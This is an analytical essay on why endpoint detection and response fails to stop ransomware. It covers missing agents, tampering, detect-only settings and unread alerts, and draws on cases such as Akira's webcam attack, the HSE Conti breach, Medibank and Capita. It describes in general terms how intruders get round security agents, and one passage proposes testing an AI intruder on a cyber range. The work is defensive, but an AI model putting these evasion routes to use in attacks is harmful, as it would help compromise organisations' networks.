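In a case S-RM investigated, EDR stopped the ransomware on one machine, and the intruder then succeeded from another. The intruder belonged to Akira, the group responsible for 15% of the incidents S-RM handled in 2024.

The intruder came in through an internet-facing remote-access service, installed a legitimate remote-control program to keep access, and copied data out of the network. Later the intruder moved to a Windows server and tried to launch ransomware, but the agent on the server recognised the file and quarantined it before it could run.

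Earlier, the intruder had scanned the network and found several small devices, including webcams and a fingerprint scanner. One webcam had critical vulnerabilities and ran a simple version of Linux, and Akira already had ransomware for Linux. The webcam had no agent, and S-RM doubts that its limited storage could have held one. The intruder took over the webcam, ran the ransomware on it and encrypted files across the victim's network.

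The malicious program ran on the webcam and encrypted the server's files remotely, so the server's agent had no malicious file to quarantine. The webcam was sending the server an unusual amount of file-sharing traffic, but nobody was monitoring the device, and the security team didn't notice.

The agent on the Windows server was installed and running, and it recorded, recognised and blocked the ransomware. The webcam had no agent, so it failed the first of the six conditions. But the intruder had already stolen data and moved between machines before the EDR blocked anything. The quarantine was also a clear warning that someone was inside the network. S-RM doesn't report whether anyone acted on it, and the intruder soon switched to the webcam. If someone had acted quickly enough, the missing agent might not have mattered.

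S-RM calls the attack novel, so webcams are probably a rare launching point, but the underlying weakness is less unusual. In its list of files from the incident, S-RM describes the Linux ransomware as a program for Linux and ESXi machines, so Akira had prepared it for much more common targets than cameras.

### When a missing agent matters

Defenders can reply that a machine with no agent is dangerous only if an intruder can reach it and do something useful from it. A camera that can communicate only with its own recorder gives an intruder little more than its footage, but a forgotten test server that stores an administrator's password may give access to the whole company.

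How useful a machine is to an intruder depends heavily on what it can reach. In Sophos' cases, intruders tried to access Active Directory, the service that manages accounts and permissions on many Windows networks, a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. A machine with no agent is therefore a much more serious gap if it can reach that service.

Segmentation divides a network into parts and permits only chosen connections between them, which reduces what an intruder can reach. S-RM recommends keeping cameras and similar devices on a segment that servers and staff computers can't access, or limiting each device to particular addresses and types of connection. *Akira ransomware group bypasses EDR via a webcam*, a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same advice. If the victim had done this, the intruder could not have used the webcam to open files on the server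 and would have needed another way around the EDR.

Network monitoring can also compensate for a missing agent, because the device's traffic still passes through equipment that can record it. A webcam rarely needs to open thousands of files on a server, so a fairly simple rule could detect one that does. But this only works if the traffic is recorded. Sophos confirmed that intruders had copied data out in 49.77% of its ransomware cases, and possible thefts brought the share to 53.92%. A lack of firewall logs contributed to the uncertainty in most of the unclear cases. An organisation that hasn't installed agents on all its computers may not be watching its network closely either, and someone still has to respond to a network alert.

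Segmentation works best for devices that need few connections. A VPN gateway has to accept connections from the internet and pass people through to the systems they use, so its owner can't cut it off. Segmentation can't separate a hypervisor from the servers an intruder wants, because those servers run on it. The hypervisor's owner can still restrict who reaches the controls, and Microsoft recommends placing administrative consoles on separate management networks or behind a VPN where possible. If the owner uses a VPN, the hypervisor's defence depends partly on the VPN gateway, which may also have no agent.

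A missing agent helps an intruder most when the other machines are well defended. Akira's attacker turned to the webcam after the server's agent had blocked the ransomware. If the agents had been in detect-only mode, the first attempt might have worked, and the attacker would then not have needed the webcam.

This makes 29.35% a poor value for $w_s$, the weight of organisations with a gap that an intruder could exploit. The figure may be too high, because the unprotected machines in some of the 194 cases may have been of no use to an intruder. It could also be too low if Sophos' investigators counted only computers that could have run an agent and left out the firewalls, hypervisors and cameras that could not.

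## Agents that intruders switch off

The Akira attacker got past a working agent by moving to a machine that had none. Other intruders tamper with the agent. Within a day, a working agent may stop reporting, stop blocking, or keep running but ignore certain files as instructed.

These changes look different to a defender. Suppose an intruder tampers with the agent on a payroll server. If the agent stops reporting, the console shows no contact after 2:10 a.m. If it only stops blocking, telemetry keeps arriving while the ransomware runs. If the intruder has set it to ignore one folder, it contacts its server on time and reports everything except the programs in that folder, so the console shows a healthy machine. In order, these changes break the conditions that the agent is running, that the policy allows blocking, and that the agent records the activity. An organisation can also choose settings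 that stop a tool from blocking, but it is tampering only when an intruder makes the change.

### Tamper protection and its gaps

An administrator of a Windows computer can normally stop or remove any program on it, so intruders try hard to get the same power. Sadayappan and colleagues call access to highly privileged accounts a critical step for ransomware groups, because it lets them disable antivirus software, delete backups and spread the ransomware. Tamper protection is meant to stop intruders from disabling the security agent. When it is on, the agent blocks changes that don't come from the organisation's security administrators, even if the person making them has full control of the machine.

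An organisation can own this feature and still have unprotected agents. IT staff can turn the protection off because they need a way to upgrade, repair and remove agents, and a technician investigating a slow database server may forget to turn it back on. Older versions of an agent may have weaker protection or none. Administrators usually apply settings to groups of machines, so a new server that nobody has put in a group may keep a weaker default. A laptop that has been switched off for two months won't have received last month's policy.

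Intruders can also hide files in folders that the agent is set to ignore, without tampering with anything. A software supplier may insist on such an exclusion for the folder where its product keeps data. In 1.7% of its 2025 investigations, Mandiant recorded intruders using file and folder exclusions to hide.

The protection also depends on who can log in as a security administrator, because an intruder with the right administrator's account has that administrator's authority over the agent. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research and incident response arm, reports that intruders used valid accounts at nearly every stage of ransomware attacks in 2025.

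### Silence as a signal

A disabled agent raises no alerts, but its server knows when each agent last made contact and can raise one when the reports stop.

Agents often go silent for innocent reasons. Suppose a company has 1,000 laptops and 100 servers. On an ordinary evening, 700 laptops stop reporting within two hours because their users have gone home, so the SOC can't infer anything from one more silent laptop. The servers run day and night, so if 15 of them go silent within ten minutes, someone should find out why. Conflicting records are even stronger evidence of a problem, such as when the firewall is recording traffic from a laptop whose agent is silent, which shows that the laptop is awake.

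This check requires records that the intruder can't delete from the machine. In its review of the second quarter of 2026, Cisco Talos (2026) found insufficient logging and visibility in 42% of its cases, up from 18% a quarter earlier. Some of those organisations kept logs only on the device that produced them, and intruders deleted them. Talos advises sending logs elsewhere to protect them from tampering. EDR agents already send telemetry to a server, which keeps whatever it received before the agent stopped reporting.

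Defenders also need time to act on the signal. Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' computers, found that the average time from an intruder's entry to ransomware was 20 hours in 2025, up from 17 in 2024 (*2026 Cyber Threat Report*, 2026). If the intruder tampers with the agents early, the SOC may have most of a day to notice. But Sadayappan and colleagues describe an attack in which one automated sequence disabled the antivirus and then ran the ransomware, which would leave the SOC almost no time.

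An alert for lost contact also misses any agent that still reports. Huntress found that intruders often wanted only to blind security tools for long enough to steal credentials and prepare the encryption, rather than shut them down at once. To catch this, defenders have to compare each machine's actual settings with the intended ones and look for a drop in telemetry.

### How often investigators find tampering

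Mandiant classifies intruders' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue's "Impair Defenses" entry has narrower entries beneath it. The other sources use their own categories. The most detailed of these sources, Cisco Talos' *2024 Year in Review* (2025), separates attempts from successes.

| Source | Cases | Finding | Attempts or successes? |
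|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | All investigations, 2025 | "Impair Defenses" in 16.5%, including "Disable or Modify Tools" in 10.2% | Not separated |
| Sadayappan and colleagues | Mandiant's ransomware cases, 2025 | Intruders tampered "consistently"; no share | Not separated |
| Huntress | Ransomware incidents, 2025 | Several groups tampered "routinely"; no share | Not separated |
| Cisco Talos | Ransomware cases, 2024 | Success in 48%, failed attempt in 4%, no attempt in 31%, unclear in 17% | Separated |
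| Cisco Talos | All cases, second quarter of 2026 | Lists techniques for impairing defences; no share | Not separated |

The breakdown in Cisco Talos (2025) shows that the 48% is a share of all ransomware cases, including those in which the intruders didn't try to disable security tools. Cisco Talos' *In 2024, threat actors prioritized stealth, simplicity, and efficiency* also gives it as a share of attacks. One passage in Cisco Talos (2025) says that ransomware groups tried to disable security tools in most cases, "succeeding nearly 50% of the time", which sounds as if half the attempts failed, but another says that they almost always succeeded.

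Investigators knew of an attempt in 52% of the cases and a success in 48%, so 92% of known attempts succeeded. The true rate could be anywhere from 70%, if all the unclear cases were failed attempts, to 94%, if all were successful ones.

Mandiant's 16.5% includes changes to a machine's firewall as well as tampering with security agents. Firewall changes occurred in 9.0% of investigations, and intruders often make them just to let their own connections through. The 10.2% for disabling or modifying tools is closer to what this section calls tampering, but it too covers more than EDR. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common target was Microsoft Defender, the antivirus that comes with Windows, and a machine that loses its antivirus may still have a working EDR agent. Intruders used software built to terminate security products in only "a handful" of those cases.

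The 10.2% probably represents only about 42 cases of this kind of tampering. The percentages in Mandiant's appendix rise in steps of about 0.24 points, as they would if the total were about 410 investigations. If that total is right, a change of a point or two next year would mean little.

Talos' 48% and Mandiant's 10.2% look far apart, but most of the difference could come from the kind of case. Intruders encrypted data in 17.7% of Mandiant's investigations. If they disabled a security tool in 48% of those, that alone would account for 8.5% of all investigations:

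$$0.177 \times 0.48 \approx 0.085 .$$

The remaining 1.7 points would require tampering in only about 2% of the other cases. The two firms have different clients and the figures come from different years, so this shows only that both figures can be right. More tampering in ransomware cases would also fit the intruders' goals, because ransomware has to run on many machines, where an agent may block it, while a thief who reads email through a stolen cloud account never has to get past one.

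Any of these counts may be too low, because an intruder who disables a tool may also remove the evidence of it. Mandiant found that intruders turned off Windows event logging in 4.4% of its cases and cleared the event logs in 4.6%. Removed evidence may also be why Talos' investigators couldn't reach a conclusion in 17% of their cases.

It is unclear whether tampering is becoming more common. Talos' summary of its 2025 ransomware findings doesn't update the 48% figure. Future counts may also not match the older ones, because Talos' mid-2026 review groups techniques under "Defense Impairment", while Mandiant's appendix uses the broader heading "Defense Evasion".

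### Is EDR weak, or is it worth attacking?

If intruders who try to switch off a security tool succeed 92% of the time, buying the tool seems to achieve little.

Talos calls the tools that intruders tried to disable "poorly configured", so its figures partly reflect how customers had set them up. The 92% figure also comes only from intrusions that became ransomware cases, so it probably excludes many failed attempts.

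The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let $q$ be the share of all attempts that succeed, $a$ the chance that an intrusion becomes a Talos case after a successful attempt, and $b$ the chance after a failed one. Talos saw 12 successes for every failure, so

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 12 \times \frac{b}{a} .$$

If an intrusion is as likely to become a Talos case after a failed attempt as after a successful one, $q$ is 92%. If it is a quarter as likely, $q$ is 75%, and if it is a twelfth as likely, $q$ is 50%. Talos does see some intrusions that end early, so $b$ isn't zero. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, Cisco Talos (2026) saw no ransomware deployed in its pre-ransomware cases and credited its own quick response. But nobody outside Talos can tell how $b$ compares with $a$.

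Intruders may instead attack EDR because it gets in their way. Huntress' report describes an incident in November 2025 in which Microsoft's antivirus detected Akira's ransomware on a customer's network. Huntress' software combined six of the antivirus alerts, and the company isolated machines across the network after an investigation. Huntress doesn't say how much the intruder had encrypted by then. It would not have had those alerts if the intruder had disabled the antivirus first.

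Some intruders avoid agents altogether. Mandiant describes an espionage group that focused on devices unable to run EDR and avoided actions likely to raise alarms. It expects more intruders to target such devices as security monitoring on ordinary computers becomes more common and more effective. This suggests that EDR catches intruders often enough to be worth avoiding.

But frequent tampering is weaker evidence than avoidance, because intruders may tamper out of habit. Huntress links four ransomware groups to more than half of the year's ransomware incidents and says they followed a common playbook that included disabling Microsoft's antivirus. If disabling a tool takes almost no effort, an intruder will do it even when the tool would have stopped only one attack in twenty.

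Intruders often don't need to tamper with security tools. In 31% of Talos' cases they made no attempt to disable any, and those intrusions still became ransomware cases, which also casts doubt on the view that EDR works when left alone. Some of the victims may have had no security tool to disable, and others may have had one that didn't block or whose alerts nobody answered.

Both readings can be true. A product can be good at recognising attacks and bad at protecting itself, as an agent without tamper protection is against anyone who has an administrator's password. The evidence that EDR obstructs intruders is fairly good, because it includes what intruders avoid as well as what they attack. It is much less clear how well a properly protected agent resists being switched off, because neither Talos' 48% nor Mandiant's 10.2% separates victims that had tamper protection on from those that didn't.

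There is even less evidence on how often tampering alerts defenders to the intruder. Talos' 4% figure counts failed attempts, but the breakdown doesn't show whether any of them raised an alarm. Successful attempts can also raise an alarm if someone is watching for agents that stop reporting.

### What a range would need

Missing agents and tampering affect different terms in the calculation of $p_{\text{real}}$. A missing agent is part of an organisation's posture before the intruder arrives, so its frequency belongs in the weights $w_s$. Tampering is something the intruder does, so it affects $p_s$, the chance of success against a given posture. To account for tampering, a tester needs a weight for the share of organisations whose tamper protection is off or incomplete. Using 48% for that share would be a mistake, because the figure also depends on how often intruders tried to tamper and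 how skilled they were.

To represent this failure, a range needs agents with the protection settings that customers actually use. That might mean full protection on most machines, an old version on one server and a forgotten exception on another. Vendors could supply realistic proportions if their consoles record each machine's setting. The intruder also needs a way to gain administrator rights, because a test that ends before that point shows little about tampering.

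The range should record when each agent last made contact, when its settings changed, and whether anyone noticed. It should also include machines whose agents go silent for harmless reasons, such as laptops that shut down in the evening and servers that restart after an update. A silent agent stands out far more among 20 machines that never turn off than among 1,000 laptops, so a test on such a range would make detection look too easy.

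Testers can measure the effect of losing security agents by switching off chosen ones themselves at a fixed point in some runs and leaving them on in others. The difference in the AI intruder's success rate shows how much those agents were holding it back. These runs leave out the risk that trying to disable an agent exposes the intruder, so testers also need runs in which the AI is free to try, and they need to count failed attempts separately from successful ones.

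## Tools set to detect but not to block

Intruders don't need to disable a security agent that its owner has set to detect-only mode. The agent is installed and running, records the attack, and has rules that match it. The defence fails at the fifth condition, because the policy doesn't allow blocking.

That policy is separate from the detection rules, so two laptops with the same version of the product can both flag update.exe and send an alert, but one will stop the program while the other lets it finish.

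### Settings that prevent blocking

A hospital with an EDR agent on every machine could be wrong to believe that the product is blocking. Blocking could be off for the whole hospital, one department or a single program.

In Rapid7's product, the mode set for the whole organisation overrides any group set to "Block". Rapid7 labels its alerts "Endpoint Detection" even when the customer has paid for prevention, so an administrator who forgets about the override won't notice it from the label.

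Administrators also write policies for groups of machines. In Rapid7's product, a machine that moves to another group automatically takes on that group's settings. If a technician moves a radiology server into a monitor-only test group during an upgrade and forgets to move it back, the security tool on that server will continue to detect attacks without blocking them, even though nobody has edited a policy.

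Within a policy, some protections can be on and others off. Rapid7's product contains several "prevention engines" (collections of rules), and an engine can respond by monitoring or blocking. The hospital might block known malicious files but only monitor for credential theft, because its own login software keeps triggering that rule. update.exe could then still read the passwords, even though most people would say the product was in blocking mode.

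Something similar seems to have happened with a web filter in a SocGholish case from the third quarter of 2024. SocGholish is malware that infects the computers of people who visit compromised websites. Cisco Talos (2024) recommended setting the filter to block "uncategorized" sites and said this could have helped prevent the attack.

Exclusions are narrower still. A backup program may open thousands of files in a few minutes, as ransomware does, so an administrator writes an exception for it. Rapid7 offers one kind of exclusion that lets the program run without interference, and another that also stops the agent from monitoring it, so analysts get no telemetry from the program. Both kinds apply to a whole group, so an exclusion needed on one pharmacy computer will also cover the other 200 machines in its group. An intruder who can run commands through the excluded program benefits from the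 exclusion on all of them.

A second security product can also stop the first from blocking. For example, Microsoft Defender Antivirus can switch to passive mode when another company's anti-malware product is installed. This does no harm if the other product blocks threats. But if a hospital is still testing that product in detect-only mode, neither one blocks, and the staff who manage each may assume that the other does.

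### How a temporary stage becomes permanent

Careful customers often start in detect-only mode because their vendor advises it. Rapid7 makes it the default and recommends it for the initial rollout. It also recommends that customers review alerts, set exclusions, and turn on tamper protection and password protection before they switch to blocking.

The guide sets no deadline for any of this. Rapid7 says the time needed depends on the number of systems, applications and teams, so a large organisation can expect a long first stage.

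That stage could plausibly last for years. The review of alerts never quite finishes, because departments keep installing software that triggers new ones. The consultants who set up the product leave when the project closes. Colleagues will blame whoever turned on blocking if it stops the payroll run, but they are unlikely to blame anyone for leaving a default alone.

Meanwhile, the console looks healthy, with every machine reporting in and alerts arriving. The company can also truthfully state on an insurer's questionnaire that it has EDR. This explanation is based on incentives, though, and Rapid7's guide gives no figures on how long customers stay in the first stage.

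### The attack on Ireland's health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, and in 2021 it had more than 70,000 devices and 54 acute hospitals. That May, criminals encrypted much of its network with Conti ransomware. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that antivirus software had detected the intruder six weeks earlier.

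On 18 March a member of staff opened a malicious emailed Excel file on a workstation. By 23 March the intruder had set up access that would survive a restart. On 31 March the workstation's antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike, a toolkit for controlling compromised machines, and Mimikatz, a program that extracts Windows passwords. According to PwC, the software was in monitor mode, so it did not block the malicious commands.

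The workstation had received no new antivirus signatures for over a year. Even with such old signatures, the software recognised both tools.

Investigators found no significant activity between 1 April and 6 May. On 7 May the intruder installed more malware on the same workstation, began using highly privileged accounts and broke into the HSE's servers for the first time. The intruder then moved into seven hospitals, and antivirus software detected some of this activity too.

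| Date in 2021 | Where | What the antivirus software detected | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | First infected workstation | Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz | Did not block, because it was in monitor mode |
| 7 May | Six HSE servers | Cobalt Strike | Raised alerts; the HSE's server settings allowed monitoring only |
| 10 May | Two systems at "Hospital C" | Cobalt Strike | Failed to quarantine the files |
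| 11 May | Several systems at "Hospital A" | Malware | Deleted it |

The HSE did not properly investigate the alerts, even after its security supplier pointed them out on 12 and 13 May. At about 1 a.m. on 14 May, the intruder ran the ransomware at the HSE and six of the hospitals.

Investigators later found encrypted files on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. Those counts are probably too low, because staff had restored or rebuilt some machines before anyone could examine them. The HSE shut down all its IT systems, and many doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

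The attackers released a decryption key on 20 May, but the HSE needed about three months to decrypt all its servers. The ransomware came 57 days after the first infection, and the HSE took another 130 days to recover 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, gives the same two figures.

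### Would blocking have stopped it?

Blocking on 31 March would have stopped two tools on one workstation. The intruder had had lasting access to that machine for eight days and could have returned with tools the antivirus software didn't recognise. Blocking would have gained the HSE time, but someone would still have had to investigate why Mimikatz was on a staff computer.

Blocking would probably have mattered more on 7 May, when the antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike on six servers at once. Blocking it there would have interrupted the intruder's spread through the network. But the intruder had highly privileged accounts by then and might have used them to turn the software off.

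Hospital A's experience suggests that blocking alone would not have been enough. Its antivirus software deleted malware on several systems on 11 May, but the intruder was browsing folders there the next day. The hospital then hired incident responders, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings, and it avoided the ransomware.

After a warning on 13 May, the Department of Health brought in responders at short notice. They installed EDR on most of its systems, and the EDR blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of them. PwC concludes that a similar response by the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption. This is good evidence that blocking can stop Conti, but it doesn't show how much the HSE's monitor setting contributed to the damage, because the department also changed its product and brought in new people at the same time.

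The HSE's antivirus software was also missing from some machines and misconfigured on some workstations, and nobody monitored it around the clock. The ransomware destroyed the server that collected the alerts, so the HSE could not tell which detections had reached the console.

In its finding on the antivirus software, PwC lists the monitor setting but does not explain why it was used. The HSE's circumstances fit the explanation that the setting was meant to be temporary and nobody changed it. The HSE had no single person responsible for cybersecurity and about 15 staff working on it, and one interviewee described asking for changes to security tools as a "war of attrition".

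The HSE also lacked an up-to-date central list of its applications. During the recovery, its staff had to find out who owned each one and, in some cases, what it was for. An administrator in that position would struggle to write the exclusions that Rapid7 recommends, because it is hard to judge whether an alert is harmless without knowing what the program is supposed to do.

### How often investigators find detect-only tools

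In an essay from early 2024, Cisco Talos wrote that "one of the most common findings" in its incident response work was that the victim's security technology had detected the intruder, but the intruder succeeded anyway. Talos said this was almost always because the product wasn't in blocking mode, though it gave no percentage.

The phrase "almost without fail" applies only to breaches in which a tool had detected the intruder. When a tool detects an attack that still succeeds, a setting that prevents blocking is an obvious possible cause. The statement doesn't show what share of all breaches fit this pattern. It also doesn't cover organisations in detect-only mode whose analysts stopped the intruder, since many of them never needed to call Talos.

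Talos' quarterly reviews give percentages, but for broader categories. In the second quarter of 2024, Cisco Talos (2024) found vulnerable or misconfigured systems, or a lack of proper multifactor authentication, in nearly all its cases. That category would include an unpatched web server.

In its review of the third quarter, Cisco Talos attributed nearly 30% of incidents to EDR that was missing from some systems, poorly configured, or both. In nearly 20% of cases, network security tools were misconfigured or not fully enabled. According to a post by Cisco, misconfigured or missing EDR was a factor in over 25% of incidents in a different quarter.

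If Talos counts detect-only mode as poor configuration, fewer than 30% of the third quarter's incidents involved EDR in that mode. The share could be far lower, because that figure also includes victims that had no agent on some machines or had agents with other faults.

The two Cisco Talos reviews from 2026 don't list badly configured security tools among the main weaknesses. Both list authentication abuse, poor logging and exposed or unpatched systems, in slightly different terms, and the second-quarter review adds unlimited outbound email.

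The problem may have become less common, but the mix of cases has also changed. Ransomware made up just over 20% of Talos' cases in the second quarter of 2026, whereas ransomware and data-theft extortion together made up nearly 40% in the third quarter of 2024. More than half of the 2026 intrusions with a known entry point began with phishing, and many of those involved cloud email accounts. Whether a security agent on a laptop is set to block or only to detect makes little difference when an attacker logs in to a mailbox from elsewhere.

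Neither these reports nor S-RM's give a rate for detect-only mode, so the weight $w_s$ for organisations with working agents that don't block is a guess. Insurance brokers may be able to improve on it. Marsh's researchers found fewer breaches among organisations that used blocking mode, so they must have asked customers whether they used it.

### The case for leaving blocking off

A tool that blocks will sometimes stop a harmless program. This is a nuisance on an office laptop, but it can halt a production line in a factory or delay a scan or blood test in a hospital. An organisation with a SOC staffed day and night can argue that detect-only mode gives it most of the benefit of blocking without this risk, because an analyst can check each alert and isolate the machine if the threat is real.

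Whether the argument works depends mostly on how often the analysts are in time. Let $n$ be the number of harmless programs the tool would block in a year and $c$ the average cost of each mistake. Let $\lambda$ be the yearly chance of an intrusion that the tool would recognise, and $L$ the loss if nobody contains it. If defenders contain a share $r_0$ of such intrusions without blocking and $r_1$ with it, blocking is worth its cost when

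$$n c < \lambda L \, (r_1 - r_0) .$$

Suppose a hypothetical company would lose €100,000 a year to mistaken blocks (ten at €10,000 each) if it turned blocking on. It has a 5% yearly chance of an intrusion that would cost €10 million, an expected loss of €500,000 a year if none were contained. With blocking, it would contain 90% of intrusions. Blocking would be worth having if the company's analysts alone would contain 50%, because it would save €200,000 a year, but not if they would contain 85%, because it would save only €25,000. The company breaks even when blocking raises the share of intrusions contained by 20 percentage points.

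Cisco Talos doubts that analysts respond to alerts in time often enough for this argument to hold. It says that security teams already spend their days keeping tools running, meeting compliance rules and answering managers' questions about the latest threat in the news. When an alert arrives at 3 a.m., often nobody is watching the console. This objection is strong for an organisation like the HSE but weaker for one that pays an MDR service to watch its alerts at night.

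Talos concedes that false positives still happen but says they are much rarer than 10 or 15 years ago. It compares blocking with software updates, which companies once tested for three to six months and now install routinely. The comparison is plausible, but Talos gives no false-positive rate to support it, and its parent company sells security products.

*EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026), by the independent laboratory AV-Comparatives, provides a little evidence. The laboratory tested ManageEngine Endpoint Central with five scenarios of harmless administrative work, and the product produced no excessive or misleading alerts. But five scenarios are few compared with the HSE's 1,087 applications, and AV-Comparatives publishes reports only on products that pass.

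The two sides are closer than Talos' tone suggests. Talos accepts passive detection where blocking isn't feasible, but objects to organisations that run most or all of their tools that way, especially on endpoints. A hospital could therefore leave the computers that control its scanners in detect-only mode and turn on blocking wherever staff read email. Under that arrangement, blocking would have been on at the HSE's first infected workstation.

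This trade-off leaves the scanners dependent on analysts and on network segmentation. The HSE's network had little segmentation, so an intruder who got past one workstation where the scanner was set to block could still have reached many machines where it was set only to monitor.

### Testing in detect-only mode

AV-Comparatives ran its whole EDR test in detection-only mode because a product that blocked the malware at the start would have kept the testers from learning whether it could detect the later steps of the simulated attack. The attack had 14 steps, from a malicious link in an email to the theft of credentials from the server that manages the network's accounts.

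With blocking off, AV-Comparatives can run the same attack against every product from beginning to end. It says it can't reliably write malware that gets past all of them, and that using different malware for each product would make the comparison less fair.

ManageEngine's product raised alerts for 5 of the 14 steps and recorded telemetry for 13, missing only the last. AV-Comparatives counts a step as detected if there is either an alert or useful telemetry, because an analyst who searches the records can find the activity. In an organisation that relies on its SOC instead of blocking, analysts would be alerted to five steps and would have to find the other eight by searching.

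The test doesn't measure prevention, and AV-Comparatives warns readers against using it to judge prevention. With blocking on, the product might have blocked the activity that set off the first alert, ending the attack at the second step. It might also have let the activity through because the detection was too uncertain, or the intruder might have tried another method after being blocked. Readers can't tell from the number of alerts which of these would have happened.

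AV-Comparatives also says that companies usually run these products with prevention and automatic response turned on. This is compatible with Talos' experience, because detect-only mode could be unusual among all organisations but common among those that suffer a breach. AV-Comparatives gives no figure for normal use either. Some products have a simple switch for detection-only mode, while others block by design and stop blocking only after special adjustments, so the share of customers without blocking probably varies by vendor.

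## Alerts that nobody acted on

The sixth condition is that someone must read the alerts and act in time, whether or not the organisation's tools block attacks. This did not happen at the HSE, where nobody properly investigated the antivirus alerts.

### From the console to containment

Suppose the accounts clerk opens the fake invoice at 6:30 on a Friday evening, and the agent raises an alert a minute later. To isolate the laptop, someone has to receive the alert, pick it out of the queue, decide that it is real, and have the means and authority to act.

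An alert can go unread if the console sends it to a shared mailbox. The employee who used to read the mailbox may have changed jobs, or the company and its outside security provider may each assume that the other is reading it. Even if someone checks the mailbox every workday, a company with no night or weekend staff won't see a Friday evening alert until Monday morning, about 62 hours later.

Alerts then go into a queue, usually after software has given each one a priority, often on a scale from P1 (critical) down to P5. An odd program on a clerk's laptop may get a middle priority, and analysts who work from the top of the queue may never reach it. Mandiant reports that security teams regularly have more alerts than they can handle. Analysts then become numb to them, or let them pile up until someone closes them in bulk without proper analysis.

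A backlog of alerts builds quickly. If a SOC receives 200 alerts a day and always has one analyst on duty, each alert can get about seven minutes. If each one takes ten minutes, the SOC clears 144 a day, and almost 400 are waiting after a week. Closing the backlog in bulk also dismisses any alerts about real intrusions, such as the one about update.exe.

An analyst who opens the alert may still be unable to act. Isolating the payroll server stops the pay run, while isolating a clerk's laptop does little harm. If nobody has decided in advance who can approve isolating a critical machine, the analyst has to find a manager, even in the middle of the night. Some analysts can't isolate machines at all and have to ask another team to do it.

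Let $D$ be the time from the alert to the isolation of the machine, and $A$ the time the intruder needs, from the same moment, to gain a hold somewhere else. Isolating one machine contains the attack only if $D < A$, so the share of such attacks that an organisation contains this way is

$$P(D < A) .$$

Two organisations can both have a SOC and differ greatly in $D$. Three breaches show how large it can get.

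### Medibank, 2022

In 2022 criminals stole customer data from Medibank, a large Australian health insurer, and later published some of it. On 5 June 2024 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2024), the country's privacy regulator, announced that the commissioner had sued Medibank for failing to protect the personal information of 9.7 million people.

The commissioner set out the case in the OAIC's *Concise Statement* (2024), a Federal Court filing. *Landmark privacy penalty* (Dieckmann, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) described the proceedings as still under way on 17 October 2025, and no court had ruled on the allegations by then.

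| Date in 2022 | What the commissioner alleges |
|---|---|
| About 7 August | An intruder steals Medibank passwords from the personal computer of a contractor's employee |
| About 23 August | The intruder logs in to Medibank's VPN, which doesn't ask for a second proof of identity |
| 24–25 August | Medibank's EDR raises several alerts and sends them to a security team's email address |
| 25 August to 13 October | The intruder copies about 520 gigabytes of data, and the EDR raises further alerts |
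| 11 October | Medibank's security team picks up a high-severity alert and calls in investigators |
| 16 October | An investigator notices that suspicious volumes of data have left the network |
| 19–22 October | The intruder contacts Medibank and sends samples of the stolen data |

About 48 days passed between the first alerts and the investigation. According to the commissioner, neither Medibank nor its service provider appropriately triaged or escalated the August alerts. The filing doesn't settle whether the alert emails went unopened or someone read and dismissed them.

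The commissioner lists measures that Medibank could reasonably have taken, individually or in combination. They include doing a first review of every EDR alert, writing rules for passing alerts on, regularly checking the reviewers' work, and stating clearly in contracts with outside firms who is responsible for what. Medibank had 13 full-time IT security staff, so it probably couldn't have watched its console around the clock without outside help.

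The alleged data theft began around the time of the first alerts, so a quick response could have prevented most of it. Isolating one machine would not have been enough, because the intruder had the password to an administrator's account that could reach most of Medibank's systems. Medibank would have had to identify and disable that account.

### A US federal agency, 2024

In the second case, the security team missed one alert but acted on later ones. Advisory AA25-266A from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes the breach of a large, unnamed civilian agency.

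On 11 July 2024 intruders broke into a public-facing server through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps and location data. The flaw had been public for 11 days. On 15 July the agency's EDR detected a tool on that server called Stowaway, which relays an intruder's traffic into a network, but nobody at the agency noticed the alert.

The intruders spent the next two weeks scanning the network for weaknesses. On 24 July they used the same flaw to enter a second GeoServer machine. They also moved from the first one to a web server and then to a database server. On 31 July the EDR flagged a suspicious file on the database server, and further alerts followed. This time the SOC isolated the server and began an investigation, and on 1 August the agency used its EDR to contain the intrusion.

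Sixteen days passed between the alert the agency missed and the one it acted on, and by then the intruders had been inside for 20 days. CISA doesn't report what they took, if anything, so it's unclear how much harm the delay caused.

CISA attributes the missed alert to a lack of continuous review. The SOC may have noticed the later activity more easily because several alerts came from one server, whereas CISA mentions only one alert on 15 July. A SOC that reacts to clusters of alerts will tend to miss an intrusion at its earliest stage, when there are few alerts.

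The missed alert mattered more because the web server had no endpoint protection. The intruders ran Stowaway there too, and used the machine to relay traffic from their own server into the agency's internal network. Endpoint protection might have given the SOC another chance to notice them.

The agency's response plan also had no procedure for bringing in outside help. The agency couldn't give CISA remote access to its SIEM, and CISA needed a change control board's approval to install its own EDR agents. These obstacles slowed the investigation, but they arose after the agency had contained the intrusion, so they don't explain the 16 days. CISA says a rehearsal could have revealed them, but the agency hadn't tested its plan for a long time.

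### Capita, 2023

The best-documented delay occurred at Capita, a British outsourcing company whose services include administering pensions. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives times to the minute. Capita admitted the infringements and, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), agreed to pay the fine without appealing.

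| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 22, 07:52 | An employee unintentionally downloads a malicious script onto a laptop |
| 08:00 | Capita's EDR raises a P2 alert, the second-highest priority |
| About 08:50 | The SOC receives another alert, for missing its response target |
| 12:21 | The intruder logs in with a domain administrator's account, which has wide powers over the Windows network |
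| Thursday 23, 13:06 | The EDR detects malware extracting saved passwords on the laptop |
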